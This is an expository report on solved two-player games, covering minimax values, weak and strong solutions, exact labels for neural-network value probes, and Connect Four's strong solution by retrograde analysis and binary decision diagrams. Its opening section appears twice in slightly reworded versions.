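# Strongly and Weakly Solved Games: Which Positions Have a Proven Exact Value

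## Game values, the three grades of solution, and value probes

A solved game is a game for which somebody has proved the result of perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Connect Four and checkers are also solved, and so is Othello, according to a 2023 preprint. Some proofs settle every position that can come up in the game, while others settle the starting position and little else. The difference matters to anyone who wants the true value of a position from the middle of a game, but hardly to someone who only wants to know who wins from the start.

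### Positions and their values

The theory covers two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information without chance. Zero-sum means that whatever one player gains the other loses, and perfect information means that both players see everything. *Solving games*, a survey of solving methods by Heule and Rothkrantz, names some games that fall outside the theory: backgammon has dice, Stratego has hidden pieces, Monopoly has negotiation, and Rubik's cube has only one player. Poker falls outside too. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) counts one form of poker among the field's successes, but that solution is an average over very many games between players who randomise their choices, whereas a single position in chess or checkers has a single result.

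Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in a finite game of this class either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), which uses small solved games to check neural networks, also gives as part of the result that a forcing strategy never needs more moves than the game has positions. The theorem does not identify which case holds. Claude Shannon wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that every chess position is won for White, drawn, or won for Black, but that this is in effect an existence theorem, and that he knew of no practical method for sorting a general position into one of the three classes. Nobody yet has such a method for chess positions with many pieces.

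In this theory, a position includes the arrangement on the board, whose turn it is, and any part of the game's history that the rules make relevant. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) gives the example of a chess diagram in which Black faces checkmate within a few plies (a ply is one move by one player) if he has lost the right to castle, but gains a great advantage if he still has it. The right depends on whether his king and rook moved earlier in the game, which the diagram does not show. Repetition counts are also part of the position but missing from the diagram. Two identical diagrams can therefore be different positions with different values, and a researcher who records values by diagram alone will sometimes record a wrong one.

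The game-theoretic value of a position is the result when both players play perfectly from there on. The usual definition works back from the end of the game. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it from the viewpoint of the player to move. If the game is over at position p, the rules supply V(p). Otherwise

V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p·m),

where p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign switches the viewpoint: the opponent moves next, and whatever the new position is worth to the opponent, the player who has just moved loses by the same amount. This is the minimax rule in its most compact form.

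Take the following tic-tac-toe position with X to move, and score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

```
X X .
O O .
. O X
```

X has three moves. Playing in the top right square completes the top row and ends the game. O is then to move in a lost position, which has the value −1, so the move is worth +1 to X.

X can instead take the middle right square, which blocks O's row. O then has two replies. If O takes the top right corner, X fills the last square and the game is a draw, so O gets 0. If O takes the bottom left corner, X completes the top row and O gets −1. O prefers the draw, so taking the middle right square is worth 0 to X.

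X's remaining move, bottom left, doesn't stop O from completing the middle row on the next turn. The resulting position is worth +1 to O, so the move is worth −1 to X. X's three moves are worth +1, 0 and −1, and the maximum is +1, so X has a proven win.

A program that needed only this one value could have stopped after checking the first move, since no value is higher than +1. It would then have no values for the two positions that the other moves lead to. Practical solvers routinely skip positions in this way, which is the main reason a solved game can contain so many positions without a proven value.

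The recursion works only if play must eventually end. If pieces can move back and forth, a position can recur, and the formula then defines its value in terms of itself. A rule for repeated positions fixes this. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014), for example, treats them as draws.

The minimax rule also works from the top down. For its experiments, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) generates artificial games by drawing a value v for the starting position, giving one of the next positions the value −v, and sampling values for the others. None of these may be below −v, or the player to move would have something better than v. Repeating this down the tree produces a game in which every position's value is known before any search, unlike in a real game.

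### One position, several scales

The recursion works with whatever numbers the rules assign to finished games, and Takizawa points out that different numbers define different games, possibly with different best moves. The coarsest scale in common use is the WDL value, which records only win, draw or loss. A finer scale records the margin, which is the difference in discs in Othello or in captured pieces in awari, an African sowing game.

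The sign of an exact margin gives the exact WDL value. Replacing margins with their signs never reverses the order of two results, and switching to the other player's viewpoint negates both the margin and its sign, so taking the sign at the end of the game gives the same value as taking it after the whole recursion. A WDL value doesn't determine the margin, because a proof that a position is a win leaves the size of the win open. A move can also be perfect play on the WDL scale but a mistake on the margin scale, for example if it wins by two discs when another move wins by ten.

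Distance to the end is another separate scale, and Gévay and Danner explain why solvers need it. In a game with cycles, a program that has a complete table of WDL values and always picks a move that keeps the win can still move among won positions forever. Choosing randomly among the winning moves does not really help, because the games may become very long. The standard remedy is to also store a depth to win for every position that is not a draw. This is the number of moves until the end if the winning side wins as fast as it can and the losing side delays as long as it can.

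Heule and Rothkrantz note that chess tables store the number of moves to mate or to "conversion", the point at which the game passes into another, already solved endgame, while checkers databases sometimes store only whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Such a database gives a position's exact value but not its distance from a win, so even a complete one cannot be used to test whether a network represents that distance.

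### What "solved" means

By the early 1990s people were using the word "solved" for several different achievements. In his doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) distinguished three of them, crediting the first two names to Paul Colley and the third to Donald Michie. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the game-theoretic value of its initial position is known. It is weakly solved when we also have a strategy for both players that obtains at least this value from the initial position under reasonable resources. It is strongly solved when we have a strategy for both players that obtains the value of every legal position from that position, also under reasonable resources.

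Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weakly solved game. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. No game can end in a draw. Around 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player has a winning strategy on every n×n board, using an argument now called strategy stealing. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then ignore it and follow that strategy as if moving second. Whenever the strategy requires a cell that the extra stone already occupies, the first player places a new stone anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player has one.

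The argument gives the exact value of the empty Hex board at every size, but it doesn't show what to play or give the value of any other position. Those results have required computation for each board size. According to Müller, there are strong solutions up to 6×6, and solvers had solved all the opening moves on 9×9 by 2012 and the centre opening on 10×10 by 2013.

Allis uses tic-tac-toe to illustrate the difference between weak and strong solutions. In the position above, O has just left X's top row unblocked. With a strong solution, X takes the win, but with only a weak one, X may block in the middle right and accept a draw. The weak solution is still correct, because it only has to guarantee the value of the starting position, which is a draw. It need not include this position's value of +1.

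Allis also shows that the grades are nested. Any strong solution is also a weak one, and any weak solution gives the value of the starting position, since the strategy can play both sides of a single game and the result is that value. A strong solution is useful as a source of labels because this method works from every position the solution covers, whereas a weak solution justifies it only from the start. Takizawa's 2024 paper adds a semi-strong grade between weak and strong, for positions that can arise while at least one player follows a fixed optimal policy.

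Later authors have reworded the definitions, and some of the changes are substantive. Heule and Rothkrantz, following a version by Thomas Lincke, require a weak solution to provide a strategy only for the first player. This is enough if the game is a first-player win, because the second player cannot do worse than lose. If the game is a draw, their definition omits half of what Allis required, namely a strategy for the second player to hold the draw.

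A more consequential disagreement is over which positions a "strong" solution must cover. Allis wrote "all legal positions". Müller keeps that wording, as does Garrido Merchán, who takes it from a 2002 survey of the field. But Gévay and Danner require a strategy only from positions reachable from the start, and Takizawa does much the same, both in the 2024 paper and in *Othello Is Solved* (2023). The two sets differ. For example, a tic-tac-toe board with three X's along the top and three O's along the bottom has the right number of marks but cannot be reached, because play stops at the first completed row.

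Whether a strong solution includes unreachable positions matters little in tic-tac-toe, but in larger games it determines how much work a solver has to do and which positions end up in the table. Gévay and Danner also computed values for unreachable positions in Nine Men's Morris, using versions in which the players start with unusual numbers of stones to place, and they call the result an extended strong solution. Those extra values are exact, but a network trained only on standard games may have had no such positions in its training data. In this report, "strongly solved" means that the value of every reachable position is known, which is the narrower sense and the more common one in recent work on solving.

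### The clause about resources

Without the phrase "under reasonable resources" in the definitions, every finite game would count as solved, because minimax recursion gives perfect play in all of them and is easy to program. Allis notes that a search through the full game tree would then count as a strategy for chess, and chess would be weakly solved, even though the program would never finish computing its first move and nobody would know whether White wins.

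Othello shows how far off this is. Heule and Rothkrantz repeat an estimate of about ten moves at each of 58 turns, which gives about 10^58 lines of play. A machine that checked a billion lines per second would need around 3 × 10^41 years to check them all.

Allis suggests that "reasonable" should typically mean a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes of computation per move. He admits that this limit is open to discussion. It also changes as hardware improves, so whether a program counts as a solution can depend on the year. Later definitions keep the condition but word it slightly differently. Heule and Rothkrantz write "within reasonable time", and Takizawa's Othello paper uses "under reasonable computational resources".

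A game can be solved by Allis's standard and still be a slow source of labels for a researcher who needs values in bulk. Several minutes a move is ample for a program playing a single game, but at five minutes each, labeling 100,000 positions would keep one machine busy for nearly a year. The self-play study quoted earlier had a similar problem with Hex. The Hex solver needed so much computation that the researchers could not sort Hex positions as finely as Connect Four positions, and for one test they used 128 positions, all two plies into the game, half won and half lost.

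### Value probes and their labels

Researchers want values in bulk partly because of a technique for looking inside neural networks. A network that plays a game turns each position into long lists of numbers, its activations, layer after layer, before it outputs a move or an evaluation. A value probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict the position's value from these activations, while the network itself stays fixed. In the simplest design the researcher runs many positions through the network, records the activation vector h at one layer, and fits

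ŷ = w·h + b

to the labels of some of the positions, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The remaining positions serve as the test. If the fitted formula predicts their labels well, then that layer carries information about the value in a form that a very simple reader can pick up.

Linear probes of this kind can also predict properties of a player. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the same formula to predict, from a numerical summary of a whole playing policy, how much that policy earns against an opponent who moves at random. A value probe, as the term is used here, predicts a property of a position, and what its results show depends on where the labels come from.

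An exact label is a position's proven game-theoretic value. It depends only on the rules, not on how well anyone plays. Garrido Merchán gives this as the reason for testing networks on games small enough to enumerate, where correctness is "decided rather than estimated" and an unlucky sample cannot explain a failure.

Most positions in most games have no such label, and the obvious substitutes are the outcomes of games and the evaluations of strong programs. The two are closely related. For example, AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, has a network whose value output estimates the probability of winning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its makers recorded the outcome of each self-play game as +1 or −1 and fitted the value output to these outcomes. The output therefore approximates how often players like AlphaGo Zero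 win from a given position, which agrees with the game-theoretic value only to the extent that those players make no mistakes that change the result.

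## Game values, the three grades of solution, and value probes

A game is solved when someone has proved the result of perfect play. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is always a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Connect Four and checkers are also solved, and so is Othello, according to a 2023 preprint. Some proofs establish the value of every position that can come up in the game, while others establish the value of the starting position and little else. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants the true value of a position from the middle of a game, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know who wins.

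### Positions and their values

The theory covers two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information without chance. Zero-sum means that whatever one player gains the other loses, and perfect information means that both players see the whole position. *Solving games*, a survey by Heule and Rothkrantz, names some games that fall outside the theory: backgammon has dice, Stratego has hidden pieces, Monopoly has negotiation, and Rubik's cube has only one player. Poker also falls outside, although researchers speak of solving it and Müller's *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023) counts one form of it among the field's successes. The solution to that form is an average over very many games between players who randomise their choices, whereas a position in chess or checkers has a single result.

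Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in a finite game of this class either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), which uses small solved games to check neural networks, states a further part of the result, that a forcing strategy never needs more moves than the game has positions. The theorem does not identify which case holds. Claude Shannon made this point about chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that every chess position is won for White, drawn, or won for Black, but that this is in effect an existence theorem, and he knew of no practical method for determining which of the three classes a general position belongs to. There is still no such method for chess positions with many pieces on the board.

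In this theory, a position includes the arrangement on the board, whose turn it is, and any part of the game's history that the rules make relevant, such as repetition counts. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) describes a chess diagram in which Black faces checkmate within a few plies (a ply is one move by one player) if he has lost the right to castle, but gains a great advantage if he still has it. That right depends on whether his king and rook moved earlier in the game, which the diagram does not show. Two identical diagrams can therefore represent positions with different values, so recording values by diagram alone will sometimes produce errors.

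The game-theoretic value of a position is the result when both players play perfectly from there on. The usual definition works back from the end of the game. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it from the viewpoint of the player to move. If the game is over at position p, the rules supply V(p). Otherwise

V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p·m),

where p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign switches the viewpoint: the opponent moves next, and whatever the new position is worth to the opponent, it costs the player who has just moved the same amount. This is the minimax rule in its most compact form.

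Take the following tic-tac-toe position with X to move, and score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

```
X X .
O O .
. O X
```

X has three moves. Playing the top right square completes the top row and ends the game. O is then to move in a lost position, which has the value −1, so the move is worth +1 to X.

X can instead block O's row by taking the middle right square, which leaves O two replies. If O takes the top right corner, X fills the last square, nobody has a line, and O gets 0. If O takes the bottom left corner, X completes the top row and O gets −1. O prefers the draw, so taking the middle right square is worth 0 to X.

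X's remaining move, bottom left, doesn't stop O from completing the middle row on the next turn. The resulting position is worth +1 to O, so the move is worth −1 to X. X's three moves are therefore worth +1, 0 and −1, and since the maximum is +1, X has a proven win.

A program that needed only this value could have stopped after the first move, because +1 is the highest possible value. It would then have no values for the two positions that the other moves lead to. Practical solvers use this shortcut constantly, and it is the main reason a solved game can contain so many positions without a proven value.

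The recursion needs a finite game. If pieces can shuffle back and forth, a position can be its own descendant, and the formula then defines the position's value in terms of itself. A rule about repetition fixes this. For example, *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) treats repeated positions in that game as draws.

The same rule also works from the top down. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) generates artificial games by drawing a value v for the starting position, giving one of the next positions the value −v, and sampling values for the others so that the minimax rule still holds. None of the next positions can have a value below −v, because the player to move could then get more than v. Repeating this down the tree produces a game in which every position's value is known before any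 search. This method can't be used to find the values of real games.

### One position, several scales

The recursion works with any numbers the rules assign to finished games, and Takizawa points out that different numbers define different games, which may have different best moves. The coarsest scale in common use, the WDL value, records only win, draw or loss. A finer scale records the margin, which is the difference in discs at the end of an Othello game, or in captured pieces at the end of awari, an African sowing game.

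The sign of an exact margin gives the exact WDL value. Replacing each margin by its sign never reverses the order of two results and is consistent with the change of viewpoint between players, so taking the sign at the end of the game gives the same value as taking it after the whole recursion. An exact WDL value does not determine the margin, since a proof that a position is a win leaves the size of the win open. The best moves can also differ between the two scales. If one move wins by two discs and another wins by ten, the first is perfect play on the WDL scale but a mistake on the margin scale.

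Distance to the end is a separate scale, and Gévay and Danner explain why solvers need it. In a game with cycles, a program that has a complete table of WDL values and always picks a move that keeps the win can still move among won positions forever. Choosing at random among the winning moves does not really help, because the games may become very long. The standard remedy is to also store a depth to win for each position that is not a draw. This is the number of moves until the end if the winning side wins as quickly as possible and the losing side delays as long as possible.

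Heule and Rothkrantz note that chess tables store the number of moves to mate or to "conversion", the point at which play passes into a simpler endgame, while checkers databases sometimes store only whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Such a database gives the exact value of a position but not the distance to a win, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a network represents that distance.

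### What "solved" means

In his doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) found no consensus on the word "solved" and distinguished three meanings. He credits the first two names to Paul Colley and the third to Donald Michie. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the game-theoretic value of its initial position is known. It is weakly solved when a strategy is known that obtains at least this value for both players from the initial position, under reasonable resources. It is strongly solved when a strategy is known that, under reasonable resources, obtains the value of every legal position for both players.

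Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. No game of Hex can end in a draw. Around 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player must have a winning strategy on every n×n board, by an argument called strategy stealing. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. Whenever the strategy requires a cell that the extra stone already occupies, the first player places a new stone anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player has one.

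The argument gives the exact value of the empty board at each size, but not the moves that achieve it. Everything else about Hex has had to be computed separately for each board size. According to Müller, Hex has been strongly solved on boards up to 6×6, and solvers had worked out all the opening moves on 9×9 by 2012 and the centre opening on 10×10 by 2013.

Allis illustrates the difference between weak and strong solutions with tic-tac-toe. In the position above, O has just left X's top row unblocked. A player with a strong solution takes the win, but a player with only a weak solution may block in the middle right and accept the draw, because a weak solution need not include this position's value of +1. The weak solution is still correct because it guarantees only the game's value from the start, which is a draw.

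Allis also shows that each grade includes the one below. Any strong solution is also a weak one, and any weak solution gives the value of the starting position, since the strategy can play both sides of a single game to find the result. Strong solutions are especially useful as a source of labels because this method works from every position they cover, while with a weak solution it is guaranteed to work only from the start. Takizawa's 2024 paper adds a semi-strong grade between weak and strong, for positions that can arise while at least one player keeps to a fixed optimal policy.

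Later authors have reworded the definitions, sometimes changing their meaning. Heule and Rothkrantz, following a version by Lincke, require a weak solution to provide a strategy only for the first player. If the first player wins, this change makes no difference, because the second player needs no strategy to get a loss. If the game is a draw, it omits Allis's requirement that the second player also have a strategy that secures the draw.

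A more consequential disagreement is over which positions a "strong" solution must cover. Allis wrote "all legal positions". Müller keeps that wording, and Garrido Merchán uses nearly the same, taken from a 2002 survey of the field. Gévay and Danner require a strategy only from states that play can reach from the starting position, and Takizawa (2023) says the same in slightly different words in *Othello Is Solved*. The two sets differ. For example, a tic-tac-toe board with three X's along the top and three O's along the bottom has the right number of marks, but no game can reach it because play stops at the first completed row.

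Whether a solution includes unreachable positions matters little in tic-tac-toe, but in larger games it determines how much work a solver has to do and which positions end up in the table. Gévay and Danner deliberately went beyond the reachable positions by also computing values for versions of Nine Men's Morris in which the players start with unusual numbers of stones to place. They call the result an extended strong solution. The extra values are exact, but the training data of a network trained only on standard games may not include such positions. From here on, "strongly solved" has the narrower meaning that the value of every reachable position has been established.

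### The clause about resources

The definitions need the phrase "under reasonable resources" because a short minimax program can, in principle, play any finite game perfectly. Allis notes that without the phrase, one could argue that chess was weakly solved, since a search through the full game tree would count as a strategy. Yet nobody would know whether White wins, because the program would never finish computing its first move.

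Heule and Rothkrantz repeat an estimate that Othello offers ten moves at each of 58 turns, which gives a tree of about 10^58 lines of play. A machine that checked a billion lines per second would need around 3 × 10^41 years to check them all.

Allis suggests that "reasonable" should typically mean a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes of computation per move. He admits that this limit is open to discussion. It also changes with the hardware, so whether a program counts as a solution can depend on the year. Later versions of the definition keep the clause but reword it as "within reasonable time" (Heule and Rothkrantz) or "under reasonable computational resources" (Takizawa's Othello paper).

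A program that takes several minutes per move is fast enough to play a single game but too slow for a researcher who needs values for many positions. At five minutes each, 100,000 positions would keep one machine busy for nearly a year. A game can thus be solved by Allis's standard and still require a lot of computation to label its positions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* reports a similar problem with Hex. The solver required too much computation to sort Hex positions as finely as those of Connect Four, and one test used 128 positions, all two plies into the game, half won and half lost.

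### Value probes and their labels

Researchers want values in bulk partly because of a technique for looking inside neural networks. A network that plays a game turns each position into long lists of numbers, its activations, layer after layer, before it outputs a move or an evaluation. A value probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict the position's value from these activations, while the network itself stays fixed. In the simplest design the researcher runs many positions through the network, records the activation vector h at one layer, and fits

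ŷ = w·h + b

to the labels of some of the positions, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The remaining positions serve as the test. If the fitted formula predicts their labels well, then that layer carries information about the value in a form that a very simple model can extract.

Linear probes can also predict facts about a player. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) applies the same formula to a numerical summary of a whole playing policy to predict how much that policy earns against an opponent who moves at random. A value probe is meant to predict a fact about a position, and the meaning of its result depends on where the label comes from.

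An exact label is a proven game-theoretic value attached to one position. It depends only on the rules, not on how well anyone plays. Garrido Merchán gives this as the reason for testing networks on games small enough to enumerate, because correctness is then "decided rather than estimated" and one cannot blame a failure on an unlucky sample.

Most positions in the larger games have no such label, and the obvious substitutes are the outcomes of games and the evaluations of strong programs. The two are closely related. For example, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, has a value output that estimates the probability of winning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the program's training records the outcome of each self-play game as +1 or −1 and penalizes poor predictions of that outcome. The value output therefore approximates how well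 players like AlphaGo Zero do from a given position. This agrees with the game-theoretic value only to the extent that those players make no mistakes that change the result.

In the tic-tac-toe position, the average outcome can differ from the proven value. If X chooses among the three moves at random and O answers perfectly, X wins a third of the games, draws a third and loses a third. The average outcome is then 0, although the position's proven value is +1. Playing more games only makes the estimate of 0 more precise.

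Strong programs make far fewer errors than that, but they make some. Takizawa, whose Othello computation started from estimates based on the engine Edax, notes that the solved values sometimes differed from those estimates. A starker case comes from Pokémon battles, which fall outside the class of games considered here because they involve chance and hidden choices. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) uses test positions in which an exact search certifies a win or a loss, and one of its self-play networks rated the certified losses at +0.22, on a scale where a loss is −1. The paper attributes this to positions that self-play had failed to cover. The certified positions exposed an error that more training on the same sort of games would presumably not have revealed.

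Errors in engine labels can distort a probe's score because they are not random. If the engine resembles the probed network, the two may misjudge the same positions, and a probe that recovers the network's mistake is scored as correct. With exact labels, that prediction is correctly scored as an error.

An engine's estimate can contain information that the exact label omits. Gévay and Danner observe that many drawn positions in Nine Men's Morris are much harder for one side, which could lose after a single mistake, while the other side can make small mistakes without losing. The exact WDL label for all of them is 0, but an engine that outputs +0.3 in such a position may be giving a sensible forecast of a game between fallible players. A probe may therefore do badly on exact labels because the network tracks practical chances rather than perfect play, so a researcher needs to decide beforehand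 which of the two the probe is meant to find.

If the target is perfect play, labels can come only from proven results, and the positions these cover vary by game. A position may have an exact value on one or more scales, only a bound (a proof that its value is at least or at most some result), or nothing. An ultra-weak solution such as Nash's proves the value of only the starting position, while a strong solution gives the value of every reachable position, on whatever scale the solver stored.

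## Strong solutions of whole games: Connect Four and others

Most strong solutions come from retrograde analysis, which starts with finished positions and works back to compute the values of earlier ones. Unlike the forward search in the tic-tac-toe example, it computes a value for every position, so it needs time and storage for each one.

### Retrograde analysis

Gévay and Danner describe a version that handles games with cycles. The program lists every position and labels the finished ones as wins or losses for the player to move. It gives every other position a counter, set to its number of legal moves. It then takes labeled positions from a queue, shortest depth to win first, and finds each one's predecessors, the positions one move before it.

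If the labeled position is a loss, any unlabeled predecessor is a win, because the player there can move into it and leave the opponent in a lost position. If the labeled position is a win, the program subtracts one from the predecessor's counter. When a counter reaches zero, every move gives the opponent a win, so the predecessor is a loss. Each newly labeled position joins the queue with a depth one greater than that of the position that settled it. Once the queue is empty, every unlabeled position is a draw.

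Suppose a game has five positions. In T the game is over and the player to move has lost. The moves from the others are:

```
P: to T or S
R: to P
S: to P or U
U: to S
```

T is a loss at depth 0, so P is a win at depth 1. P has two predecessors, R and S. R's only move leads to P, so its counter falls to zero and R is a loss at depth 2. S's counter falls from 2 to 1, because the move to U remains. R has no predecessors, so the queue is empty, and S and U, which are still unlabeled, are draws. The player at S avoids P by moving to U, and the opponent has to move back to S. The program labeled P without knowing the value of S, since one winning move is enough to make P a win.

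In general, an unlabeled position has no move that leaves the opponent lost, or it would have been labeled a win. Unless it is a finished draw, it has at least one move to another unlabeled position, or its counter would have reached zero and it would have been labeled a loss. Both players can therefore stay among the unlabeled positions forever, and neither can force a win. If the rules treat repetition as a draw, these positions are draws.

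Gévay and Danner checked their tables with a separate program that compared each position's value and depth with those of its successors. The depths are essential to this check. If S were labeled "win" and U "loss", both labels would satisfy the minimax rule, because each would justify the other. But each position's depth would have to be one more than the other's, which is impossible.

### Connect Four before the lookup table

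In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four of their own discs wins, and a full board without such a line is a draw. Because every move adds a disc, no position can recur, so the game doesn't need the rule about leftover positions.

John Tromp, in *John's Connect Four Playground*, credits the first solution to James D. Allen, who announced it in an online programming group on 1 October 1988. Fifteen days later, Victor Allis announced his own solution, based on rules about Connect Four strategy. The first player wins by starting in the centre column. Of the six other opening moves, two lead to a draw and four lose, but a weak solution can omit these values.

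Tromp set out to solve Connect Four strongly by compiling the exact values of all positions at ply 8, when each player has four discs on the board. This took about 40,000 hours of computation on workstations at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam. A program can find the value of an earlier position by searching forward to ply 8 and applying the minimax rule to the stored values, and of a later one by searching to the end of the game. Tromp reports that this takes seconds for any position.

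Whether this counts as a strong solution depends on whether the values have to be in a table. Allis's definition requires a strategy but not a table, and a small database combined with a fast search provides one. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, accepts that Tromp's database "effectively" solved the game strongly. In a 2026 Hacker News discussion, *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, Tromp responded to an article that put the size of a strong solution at 14 terabytes. He called this "an overly strict interpretation of strong solution" and pointed out that his own database compresses to only 12 kilobytes.

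Faster hardware has made the database less important. In the same discussion, Tromp posted a run in which one core of a typical 2013 computer solved the game from the empty board in under two and a half minutes. That is within Allis's time limit, so a search program without a database would arguably now qualify as a strong solution, provided no other early position is much harder. Pascal Pons's *Connect 4 Solver* computes the exact outcome of any position and the number of moves to the end using alpha-beta search, a forward search that skips moves that cannot change the result.

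A table is still faster for labeling in bulk, since a search that took two seconds per position would need 23 days on one core to label a million. Tromp donated a much smaller set from his database to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. *Connect-4* (1995) contains 67,557 positions at ply 8, a little over a third of the total at that ply, with exact WDL values. It excludes positions where someone has already won or the next move is forced, so a probe trained on it would have no examples of immediate threats or of other stages of the game.

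### Böck's method

At two bits per position, a plain table of WDL values for Connect Four would need more than a terabyte. Böck reduced this by storing whole sets of positions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Each node in a BDD holds a yes/no question about one feature of the board. To check whether a position is in the set, a program starts at the top node and follows the branch for each answer until it reaches 1, meaning the position is in the set, or 0, meaning it is not.

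Each question is about one of the 50 true-or-false variables in Böck's encoding of the board: seven for each column and one for the player to move. In each column, a true value marks the lowest empty cell. Below this marker, true means the first player's disc and false means the second player's. The seventh variable holds the marker when all six cells are full. A lookup checks each variable at most once, so it takes at most 50 steps.

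A BDD saves space by storing a continuation only once wherever two branches continue in the same way. Connect Four has 4,531,985,219,092 positions, and Böck represented the set of all of them with 59,853,336 nodes, or one node for about every 76,000 positions. A program can also apply "and", "or" and "not" directly to BDDs, without listing the positions in the sets they represent.

The computation has two passes. The forward pass starts with the empty board and computes the set of positions at each ply from the set before it, by applying all legal moves at once to the positions in which the game is not yet over. The backward pass starts at ply 42 with the full boards. If the last disc completed a line of four, the player to move has lost, and otherwise the game is a draw. For each earlier ply i, the program then computes

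win(i) = open(i) and pre(lost(i+1))

draw(i) = open(i) and pre(draw(i+1)) and not win(i)

lost(i) = all other positions at ply i

Here open(i) is the set of positions at ply i where the game is not over, and pre(A) is the set of positions with at least one move into A. In this version, the leftover positions are losses. The program can identify draws directly because it has already solved every position at the next ply.

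This approach predates Böck, but earlier attempts at the standard board had memory problems. Edelkamp and Kissmann proved in *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search* that a BDD for all the positions could stay fairly small if play continued after a line of four. The rule that ends the game there makes the number of nodes grow exponentially with the size of the board. Edelkamp, Kissmann and Rohte describe a later method in *Symbolic and Explicit Search Hybrid through Perfect Hash Functions* that switches to a different representation when memory runs out. According to Böck, solving the standard board that way was estimated to take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB of memory.

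Böck's program took 47 hours on one core of a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory. It needed a newer encoding because the older one, with 85 variables, didn't fit in memory. The program produced a table of 89.6 GB, about a sixth of a bit per position. The table's figures agree with those of Edelkamp and colleagues for the part of the game they had solved, and the total number of positions matches an earlier independent count.

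Storing the values takes most of the space. At ply 27, for example, a BDD of all the positions needs 28 million nodes, but separate BDDs for the won, drawn and lost positions need over 1.1 billion in total. The set of positions produced by the rules is fairly regular, much more so than the boundary between winning and losing.

Böck notes that the drawn positions don't need to be stored, because any position that is neither won nor lost must be drawn. This holds only for reachable positions. Researchers sometimes edit boards when testing a network, and looking up a board that no game can produce would return "draw" unless the program separately checks whether the board is reachable.

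### What the table contains

Of all positions in the game, 51.1 percent are forced or completed wins for the first player, 46.2 percent are losses and 2.7 percent are draws. The proportions change a lot from ply to ply, as these figures calculated from the appendix to Böck's paper show. Wins and losses are the first player's.

| Ply | Positions | Won | Drawn | Lost | Already ended by a line of four |
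|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 184,275 | 67.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 558,186 | 35.4% | 7.7% | 56.9% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 394,591,391 | 64.7% | 2.7% | 32.6% | 9.9% |
| 24 | 60,830,813,459 | 56.9% | 1.4% | 41.7% | 24.1% |
| 32 | 488,906,447,183 | 45.4% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 41.0% |
| 33 | 496,636,890,702 | 58.7% | 2.1% | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| 40 | 22,695,896,495 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 56.0% | 52.8% |
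| 42 | 1,459,332,899 | 0% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Nearly all the positions occur late in the game. The first 20 plies account for 0.3 percent of the total, and plies 28 to 37 for more than 80 percent. In 42 percent of all positions, one player has already completed a line of four, so the exact label is trivial. A random sample from the whole table would contain very few positions that look like the opening or early middle of a normal game.

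The player to move has a large advantage. That player has a win in 68 percent of positions at ply 8, when the first player is to move, and in 57 percent at ply 9, when the second player is. This is presumably because most of these positions arise only through bad moves, and the player to move has the first chance to exploit the latest one. The pattern appears to reverse at plies 32 and 33 only because so many games have ended, and a finished game counts as a loss for the player to move. Among the unfinished positions at ply 32, the player to move wins 77 percent, so a probe could reach 77 percent accuracy on them by always predicting a win for that player.

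The table doesn't record how many moves a win or loss takes. To find the fastest win or slowest loss, Böck added an alpha-beta search that uses the table to avoid trying losing moves in won positions. From the empty board, the search takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins in 41 plies, which leaves one cell empty. Without the table, it takes 128 seconds.

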